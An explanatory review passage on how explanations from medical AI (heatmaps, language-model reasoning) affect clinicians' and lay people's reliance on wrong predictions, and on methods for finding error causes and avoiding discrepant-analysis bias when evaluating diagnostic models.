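Language models can give their reasons in ordinary sentences, which are easier to understand than a heatmap. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared the two in a pair of experiments that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Each participant saw predictions in one of four forms:

- the prediction and the model's confidence, with no explanation;
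- the same with a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- the same with similar images that have the predicted diagnosis;
- the same with a written explanation from a language model.

One network made the prediction, and the language model then generated reasons for it, so the written explanations did not describe how the classifier worked. When the prediction was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer.

#### Lay people

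In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether a mark on the skin was melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. Each saw twelve images, and the model was right about ten of them. Their average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the model's help. The table shows the change in percentage points for each form of advice.

| Form of advice | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
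| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more an explanation helped when the model was right, the more it harmed when the model was wrong, as one would expect if explanations mainly made people more willing to follow the model. Written explanations had the best overall result only because the model was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, written explanations would do better than the prediction alone only when the model was right more than about 58% of the time.

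The written explanations rarely described features that were not there. In one example, the model mistook an irregular but benign mole for melanoma. The explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, a recognised sign of melanoma, so it sounded medically reasonable. A reader could have checked every feature it mentioned and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

#### Primary care physicians

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of twelve images of skin conditions. The model was right in about 79% of cases. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases without help and in about 33% with it. When the model was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians can resist the model's errors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's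 department, Columbia DBMI, calls expertise a "firewall".

This conclusion is stronger than the data allow. If physicians get only 11.5% of cases right on their own, wrong advice can lower their accuracy by at most about 11.5 percentage points. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis would have deferred to it completely with no change in accuracy. The lay people started at about 70%, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much more.

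The physicians also set aside much of the good advice. With a model that was right in 79% of cases, they listed the correct diagnosis first in only a third. They included it among their three diagnoses in about 60%, so many of them seem to have ranked the model's suggestion below their own. This caution protects against wrong advice but also reduces the benefit of right advice, so it doesn't show that they could distinguish between them.

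A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise helps. The students relied on the model more, and more of them counted as "deferential", meaning they were right only on images the model also got right. But this measure partly reflects skill. A physician who ignored the model and got 11.5% of cases right would have a 69 to 78% chance of missing all of the two or three cases the model got wrong, and so could count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate at the start.

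Physicians' confidence gives better evidence that they noticed something. With written explanations, physicians who were more confident also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the model). This benefit remained when the model was wrong. For lay people, written explanations of wrong predictions made confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

Clinicians' accuracy rose most in the group given the prediction alone, by 25.8 points against 17.7 with written explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Zewe's press article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, simplifies this result, reporting that clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

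### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result for explanations. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and one or two scans, which gave 2,020 assessments. One group worked without help. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with at most a brief reason, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

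Radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a single diagnosis, although the lower end of that interval is close to zero (0.3 to 14.2). Neither the single diagnosis nor the list significantly improved accuracy compared with working without help.

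Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists detect the model's errors. Readers can check this against how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. Most of these figures are ranges because they depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| Form of advice | Cases in which the model was right | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
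| Single diagnosis | 15 of 20 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first entry) | 13 of 20 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists overrode wrong advice about 70% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning and 69 to 75% of the time when they saw a single diagnosis, so the reasoning didn't help them reject errors any more than the single diagnosis did. They overrode wrong advice much less often when they saw a list of five diagnoses, which seems to have been harmful. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete and discourages radiologists from considering anything else.

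The step-by-step reasoning also doesn't seem to have worked by letting radiologists spot mistakes in it. When GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis with faulty step-by-step reasoning, 94.0% of radiologists followed it, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was sound. If they had been checking the steps, faulty reasoning should have made them more doubtful. With the other two forms of explanation, radiologists did agree less often when the explanation was faulty. These comparisons involve different patients, so case difficulty could explain some of the differences.

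Part of the benefit came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations, and it diagnosed one more patient correctly than when it gave a single diagnosis. That patient was one of 20 cases, or 5%, and radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so the extra correct diagnosis could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

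Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong. In those cases, radiologists who saw the list were right 95.8% of the time, and those who saw the reasoning were right 94.0% of the time. With accuracy that high, wrong advice can rarely have misled the radiologists, so this comparison provides little evidence about whether explanations help them notice errors.

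The trial is good evidence that radiologists make better diagnoses when GPT-4 reasons step by step, at least on selected teaching cases. That may be enough for a hospital that only wants better diagnoses, whether the improvement comes from the explanation or the advice. But the trial gives little reason to expect explanations to help radiologists find wrong predictions, because they found about as many when GPT-4 gave a single diagnosis.

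### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different things, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but the table shows how the effect of wrong advice changed when researchers added an explanation.

| Study | Participants | Wrong advice without explanation | Wrong advice with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Accuracy −11.3 points | −9.1 with heatmaps |
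| Sümer and colleagues | 31 geneticists | Accuracy −21.3 points | −20.5 with heatmaps |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people | Accuracy −14.6 points | −15.3 with heatmaps, −21.1 with written explanations |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians | Little change | Little change |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | 25–31% followed it | 30% with reasoning, 63–80% with a list |

None of these explanations clearly reduced the harm from wrong advice. The studies differ mostly on whether explanations increased that harm, which depends partly on the type of explanation. Heatmaps had little effect. Written explanations were more persuasive to lay people, who had little knowledge to check them against. Radiologists were no more likely to follow wrong advice when it came with reasoning, perhaps because they could compare each step with the scan.

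Expertise probably gives some protection, but less than the experiment with primary care physicians suggests. The geneticists were working in their own specialty, and wrong predictions still lowered their performance by about 21 points. AI literacy may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians even after they had been trained in it, though he cautions that the evidence of such harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs.

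Researchers disagree about when clinicians should see a model's advice. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. The share of physicians who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the advice with a written explanation before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. But the order made no significant difference to the final accuracy of either physicians or lay people. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones hardly helped.

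Both findings may be correct, since early advice could have more influence whether it is right or wrong. The best order would then depend on how often the model is right. Committing to an answer first does not always protect clinicians from wrong advice. The geneticists did this for every photograph, and many still switched to the model's wrong answer.

The source of the errors also matters. Jabbour and colleagues deliberately built a fault into their models, which gave the heatmaps a specific flaw to show. The models in the dermatology and genetics experiments made errors without a built-in fault, and such errors tend to occur in cases that people also find difficult. With the model's help, the geneticists' accuracy on faces with subtle features fell on average by 2.3 points without heatmaps and 8.3 points with them. Their accuracy on faces with obvious features rose by about 14 points in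 both groups.

However, Xu and colleagues found that people did better than the model on images with atypical symptoms or unexpected features. Clinicians may therefore be most useful as a check on the model when a patient is an outlier, though their finding comes from individual examples.

The share of wrong predictions was also unusually high in most of these experiments, from about one in six for the lay people to half in the survey by Wagner and Schlippe. A clinician who uses a good model every day may see dozens of correct predictions between errors and stop looking closely. Automation bias in routine work could therefore be worse than these experiments suggest. But clinicians can examine real patients and order more tests, which no participant in these experiments could do.

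### Noticing an error and finding its cause

Overriding a prediction shows only that a clinician preferred another answer. A radiologist may recognise a tumour on a scan and reject the model's diagnosis without knowing why the model missed it. The experiments above measured accuracy, confidence and agreement with the model, which concern whether a prediction is wrong. None of them required clinicians to sort errors by cause.

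A clinician can easily notice that the prediction "healthy" for the misclassified hip patient conflicts with the record of a recent hip replacement, but finding the cause of the conflict is harder.

In the closest work on causes, experts examine a model rather than diagnose a patient. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, used generative AI and dermatologists' judgement to investigate what drives classifiers that distinguish melanoma from similar-looking marks. An audit like this can show that a model relies on something irrelevant, which would support model failure as the explanation, but it can't show that a particular patient has recovered or that somebody entered the wrong label.

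*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* also recommends searching for causes across groups of cases, by comparing the most important features in true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. It warns that the same features may dominate both correct and incorrect predictions. A clinician who sees only one patient's explanation can't compare these groups.

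Researchers could test whether clinicians can identify the causes of misclassifications by using cases whose causes are already known, such as errors from a deliberately biased model, patients whose labels were found to be wrong on rereading the record, and patients from a population missing from the training data. Clinicians would name the cause of each error, and half of the clinicians would see an attribution. With equal numbers of the three kinds of error, guessing would be right a third of the time.

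Given the results with birds and dogs, attributions would probably help clinicians most with the biased model and least with the wrong labels. They would also need the patient's record to recognise a wrong label.

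## How experts settle a disputed case

Experts can collect information that neither the model nor its attribution contains. They can ask about symptoms, examine the patient, repeat a measurement, order a better test, or wait to see how the condition develops. This lets them distinguish causes that produce identical attributions.

### What experts can add

*Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* used a better test, CT, to check some disputed cases. The study compared software that finds rib fractures on chest X-rays with radiologists' written reports. The researchers picked 11 cases in which the software flagged a fracture that was missing from the report and the patient had also had a CT scan during the same visit. They then checked the CT for the fracture. This can show whether the software or the report was wrong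 in each case, but 11 selected cases can't show how often each was wrong.

A study of eye scans shows how several kinds of extra information help. In *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD*, Rothaus, Grün and colleagues (2026) tested software that recommends whether a patient with a disease of the central retina needs another injection. The software uses only the current scan, while the treating doctors also had earlier scans, eyesight measurements and case notes. The software's and doctors' recommendations differed in 72 of 429 examinations. Senior specialists reviewed all 72 without knowing either recommendation, first from the current scan alone, then with earlier scans, and then with the full record.

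With a slightly adjusted threshold, the software still disagreed with the specialists on 61 examinations. The published counts imply this breakdown for 60 of them:

| What the specialists found | Errors | Closest cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid or tissue changes that the software underestimated or misread | 27 | Model failure (underweighted evidence) |
| Poor image quality | 12 | Model failure (faulty input) |
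| Earlier scans or medical history needed | 7 | Model failure (missing input) |
| A decision that did not depend on disease activity, for example because the patient refused treatment | 14 | A label that does not describe the patient's condition |

Fewer than half of the errors were misreadings of an adequate scan. The specialists needed the records to recognise cases where the patient had refused an injection, since a scan doesn't show this.

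For a known patient whom a classifier calls healthy, these observations would help to separate the causes:

| Cause | Would support it | Would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model failure | An examiner who doesn't know the prediction finds the disease, and the model often misses similar patients | The examination and a better test both find the patient well |
| Patient status: recovery or mild disease | The patient does well on independent tests from the same day | The patient struggles with a task that the model doesn't measure, such as climbing stairs |
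| Patient status: wrong label | The original record does not meet the written definition of the disease | A second reader, unaware of the prediction, confirms the label |
| Outlier | The measurements lie far from the training data, and a repeat gives similar values | The measurements are ordinary, or the unusual value disappears on repetition |

An unusual value that disappears on repetition suggests a measurement fault, although some conditions really do come and go.

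### A case from start to finish

Suppose a 62-year-old woman who had a hip replacement eight weeks ago has the same measurements as the patient in the worked gait example. The model therefore gives her a 0.21 probability of being a patient and classifies her as healthy. It classifies 17 of her 20 gait cycles this way, so a single odd step doesn't explain the result. A review could go as follows.

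1. **Check the recording.** A technician compares the sensor data with a video of the same walk. The hip and knee movements match, but the foot sensor has turned, so the ankle rotation is unreliable. Replacing it with the average value changes the log-odds from −1.3 to −1.7, which still means "healthy". Ankle rotation would have to be 2.1 standard deviations above average to reach the threshold, so the fault probably did not cause the prediction.
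2. **Judge her condition without seeing the prediction.** Two physiotherapists watch the video among videos of other patients and healthy people, without knowing who belongs to which group. Both notice that she leans towards the operated side. She also needs the handrail in a stair test from the same day. This counts against a full recovery, and the surgical record confirms her label.
3. **Check the distance from the training data.** All her measurements are within one standard deviation of the mean, and their combination is common. Nothing suggests an outlier.
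4. **Read the attribution.** Hip and knee range pushed the prediction towards "healthy", which makes clinical sense. The list contains no measurement of the trunk, an omission that is easy to notice now that the physiotherapists have seen the lean.
5. **Compare similar patients.** The clinic finds 30 other patients with similar hip and knee ranges. The model calls nearly all of them healthy, but the physiotherapists see a lean in 12. The model therefore misses this problem regularly.
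6. **Repeat or follow up.** She returns six weeks later and walks with an extra sensor on her trunk. The lean has gone. This doesn't show that it was absent the first time, because she has had six more weeks to recover. The trunk sensor does detect the lean in several of the other 12 patients.
7. **Record the verdict.** The reviewers write "model failure, probably a missing trunk measurement" and note the foot sensor fault separately. If the physiotherapists had disagreed about the lean and she had not done the stair test, "undetermined" would have been the right verdict.

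Some of these steps have better support than others. The experiments on automation bias are a good reason to judge the patient before seeing the prediction, and the work on chest drains and emergency admissions supports comparing similar patients. The evidence for distance checks and attributions is weaker, so they come later and mainly suggest what to examine next. The order of the steps and the "undetermined" verdict are proposals based on reasoning. Checking the recording comes first because it takes little effort and may end the review.

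### Similar patients in the preterm-infant study

In *Context-dependent Explainability and Contestability for Trustworthy Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Güzey, Uçar and colleagues (2022) challenged individual predictions by comparing the patient with similar patients. They trained two classifiers, a random forest and a support vector machine, to recognise two dangerous conditions in premature babies, late-onset sepsis (a severe reaction to infection) and necrotising enterocolitis (a bowel disease). The data came from 24 ill and 24 healthy infants at a Turkish hospital. After a preliminary look at several general-purpose methods for explaining single predictions, the clinicians on the team recommended comparing each infant with similar infants.

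The two most important measurements were how closely heart rate and blood oxygen move together, and how lopsided the distribution of heart rates is. Both tend to rise with illness. But an immature nervous system also affects heart rate, so a doctor can't interpret the values without knowing how mature the infant is.

For each case, the researchers found the ten most similar infants by gestational age, age since birth, weight and sex. They used the Gower distance, which can combine numbers with categories:

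d = Σ wₖdₖ / Σ wₖ

For a numeric variable, dₖ is the difference between two infants divided by the variable's range in the data. For sex, dₖ is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Sex had a weight of 1 and the other three variables a weight of 2, but sex still counted heavily. Gestational age ranged over eight weeks, so two infants had to differ by four weeks to add as much to the numerator (2 × 4/8 = 1) as a difference in sex.

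The researchers plotted the ten infants' heart measurements, marked who had been ill, and drew a line by hand between the two groups. The line gave a reference value for infants of similar maturity, and a clinician could see which side the case fell on.

| Case | Random forest | Support vector machine | Label | Comparison with similar infants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ill | Ill | Healthy | Healthy |
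| 2 | Ill | Ill | Ill | Ill |
| 3 | Healthy | Ill | Healthy | Healthy |

The comparison matched the label in all three cases, including where one or both models were wrong. This is a useful demonstration, but three cases are too few to show how often the method works. The researchers drew the lines themselves and don't report that they did so without knowing the correct answers. They also didn't run a trial in which clinicians used the plots to make decisions. Ten infants are about a fifth of the dataset, so some of the "similar" infants may not have been very similar.

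The study also provides little evidence about missed patients. Every wrong prediction it shows is a false alarm, and both models had a sensitivity of 100% in a test set of about 14 infants. The comparison uses measurements that the models already had, so it could show that a model misjudged an infant's maturity but not that an important measurement was missing. The reference values also depend on the other infants' labels. Eight of the 24 ill infants had negative blood cultures, and doctors diagnosed them from symptoms and other blood tests.

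### The bias from reviewing only disagreements

Reviewing every patient is expensive, so researchers often review only those for whom the model and the label disagree. They then correct the labels and recalculate the model's accuracy. This method, called discrepant analysis in diagnostic research, usually makes the model look more accurate than it is.

The debate about discrepant analysis started with tests for infections such as chlamydia. New DNA-based tests could detect infections that the older method, growing the organism in cell culture, had missed. Green, Black and Johnson describe the usual procedure, in which a laboratory retests specimens that are positive on the new test but negative in culture, counts the confirmed ones as infected, and recalculates the new test's performance. *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) was an early critique of this procedure.

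Suppose a model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients and the labels are wrong about 50. For 30 patients, both are wrong.

| | Label right | Label wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Model right** | 880 (agree) | 20 (disagree) |
| **Model wrong** | 70 (disagree) | 30 (agree) |

The model agrees with the labels for 910 of 1,000 patients, so its measured accuracy is 91%. Experts then review the 90 disagreements without making any mistakes and find that the model was right about 20 of these patients, which raises its measured accuracy to 93%. Its true accuracy is 90%, because the model and the label were both wrong about 30 patients whom the experts didn't review. Reviewing only the disagreements therefore moved the estimate further from the true value.

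With two classes and a perfect review, the corrected accuracy is too high by the share of patients for whom both the model and the label are wrong, which is 3% here. If the model's errors had been independent of the label errors, this group would have included only about 5 patients and the bias would have been half a percentage point. Discrepant analysis is therefore most misleading when a model has learned the errors in its labels.

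The effect on missed patients can be much larger. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 people, of whom 51 have the disease. A new test and an imperfect older test give the same result for 211 people, but that result is wrong for seven of them. Six of those seven are ill people who tested negative on both. Resolving the nine disagreements raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The new test then appears to detect 45 of 46 ill people, a sensitivity of 97.8%, but it actually detects 44 of 51, or 86.3%.

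Apparent agreement can only rise in such a review, because cases can move from disagreement to agreement but not the other way. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise apparent agreement.

Researchers have disagreed about how much the bias from discrepant analysis matters. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) found that the bias usually flatters the new test, and that its size depends on the accuracy of all the tests involved and on the share of abnormal specimens. Green and colleagues considered the bias in specificity small for chlamydia testing. Hadgu disputed this, and in 2000 called the method "inappropriate and unscientific". The bias can be small under favourable conditions, but reviewing only the cases where tests disagree can't show whether those conditions hold.

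#### Sampling the agreements

The remedy is to review a random sample of the agreements too. In the example with 1,000 patients, suppose the experts also review 200 of the 910 agreements and find that model and label were both wrong in seven, or 3.5%. This suggests about 32 such patients among the 910. The model then made an estimated 910 − 32 + 20 = 898 correct predictions, an accuracy of 89.8%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between 87% and 91%, which excludes the misleading 93%.

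The calculation has to scale the sample up in this way because pooling the 290 reviewed patients would give too much weight to the disagreements, which are usually the hardest cases. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), a study of medical calculations, language models scored lower on the 50 contentious questions that physicians had worked through than on the full test.

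The sample also has to be large enough. Rothaus and colleagues rechecked 25 of the 357 examinations on which software and doctors had agreed, and changed one decision. They report that the software's accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.5% after the whole review. If the 25 were typical, about 14 of the 357 agreements were wrong, and the true accuracy was between 82% and 83%. But one change in 25 is compatible with an error rate from under 1% to about 20%, and the researchers do not say that they chose the 25 at random.

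A small random sample is especially poor at finding missed patients. In the FDA's example, 171 people tested negative on both tests, and six of them were ill. A random sample of 50 of the 171 would include fewer than two of the six on average.

#### Current practice

The problem persists in research on medical AI. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, Aslam, Phillips and colleagues (2026) evaluated software on 848 stomach biopsies in Wales. The researchers, some of whom work for the company that makes the software, accepted the diagnosis whenever software and pathologist agreed. At least two experts who knew both results discussed the remaining cases. The software detected all 40 cancers, including one that a pathologist had reported as a benign ulcer and that a tissue stain later confirmed. But the reported sensitivity of 100% covers only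 cancers that the software or a pathologist had found.

Counts from the same study can be used to estimate roughly how many cases the software and the pathologists may both have missed. The study recorded 98 cases of intestinal metaplasia, a change in the stomach lining that can precede cancer. Both found 86 of them, the software alone found seven, and the pathologists alone found five. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 0.4 more cases (7 × 5 / 86). The number could be much higher if both tend to miss the same tiny patches, and only a review of the biopsies that both called normal would reveal it.

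*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a 2023 study of software that detects blood clots in the lungs, also treated agreements as correct and let the reviewers of disagreements see the software's output. By contrast, *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections, investigated the disagreements but left the performance figures unchanged. This is sensible when nobody can review the agreements, because readers learn why the results differed without the reported accuracy being inflated.

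*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to the full remedy, though for a different task. Two language models sorted health questions into categories, and clinicians reviewed both cases where the models agreed and cases where they disagreed. Combining the two groups gave an estimated accuracy of 89.6% to 91.7%.

### When experts disagree

The calculations above assume that reviewers are always right, but experts often disagree. Rothaus and colleagues cite earlier research on 2,286 retinal scans in which specialist graders and practising doctors agreed about disease activity only 74.9% of the time. One expert's opinion is therefore weak evidence that a model failed.

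*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined how studies of eye-imaging software set their reference labels. Of 167 datasets, 29 had one grader, 43 had two, 41 had three or more, and the rest did not specify. Studies settled disagreements between graders in several ways:

- a majority vote;
- a discussion until the graders agreed;
- repeated rounds of review until they agreed;
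- a decision by an additional senior clinician.

A majority vote is simple and keeps a forceful colleague from dominating. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The gain disappears if they all make the same errors, for example because they learned the same definition, as the two clinicians in the ECG re-reading study may have done. A discussion can reveal differences in definition if the experts first write down their own judgements. Otherwise the final agreement may not show how divided they were.

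A panel's verdict can also be wrong. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, notes that researchers often adjudicate a case only once and treat the result as final. In the study, two adjudicators therefore reviewed part of the data to see how far they agreed. A hospital could likewise have two panels review a sample of its misclassified patients. If the panels often name different causes for the same error, a single panel's verdict deserves little confidence.

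For diseases without an accepted reference test, the FDA suggests that an expert panel define the criteria. It recommends that the panel do so independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects specimens. Otherwise the experts might unintentionally choose a definition that suits the model. Studies do not always report such independence clearly. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy*, a 2023 review, five of 15 studies did not state whether the graders knew the software's results.

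#### Hindsight

Knowing how a case ended can bias expert reviewers even if they never see the model's prediction. A faint shadow on an old X-ray looks much more suspicious to someone who knows the patient later had cancer. Reviewers may then conclude that the model missed something obvious, when most radiologists would have missed it too.

It helps to ask separately what the patient's condition was and whether the model should have recognised it. Reviewers should use everything available, including later tests, to answer the first question, but only the information that existed at the time to answer the second. Experts can start with the second question, using the original data with the disputed case mixed in among others, and write down their answer before they learn the outcome. Similarly, the specialists in the staged review by Rothaus and colleagues judged the current scan before they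 saw the rest of the record.

#### Undetermined cases

Some disputes have no clear answer because the diagnosis is vague. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes 17 biopsies that the software missed across two phases of a study. Fifteen of them belonged to a category for suspicious tissue that falls short of a cancer diagnosis. The category lacks clear criteria and pathologists often disagree about it, so it would be overconfident to classify all 15 misses as model failures.

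Reviewers should still count undetermined cases, because leaving them out can distort the results. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people classified 50 images from a large study of osteoarthritis. Without AI, their accuracy was 60.4% against the original labels. It was 78.4% against an independent radiologist standard on only the 27 unambiguous images. However, 21 of those 27 images belonged to the same class, so always choosing that class would have given an accuracy of 77.8%. Much of the apparent improvement came from the change in the mix of images.

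A better method is to calculate accuracy twice, counting every undetermined case first as a correct prediction and then as an error. The FDA suggests something similar for unclear test results. In the example with 1,000 patients, if experts could not settle 10 of the 90 disagreements, the two figures would differ by one percentage point. If they could not settle 60, the difference would be six points, and better evidence about those patients would be more useful than a more precise calculation.
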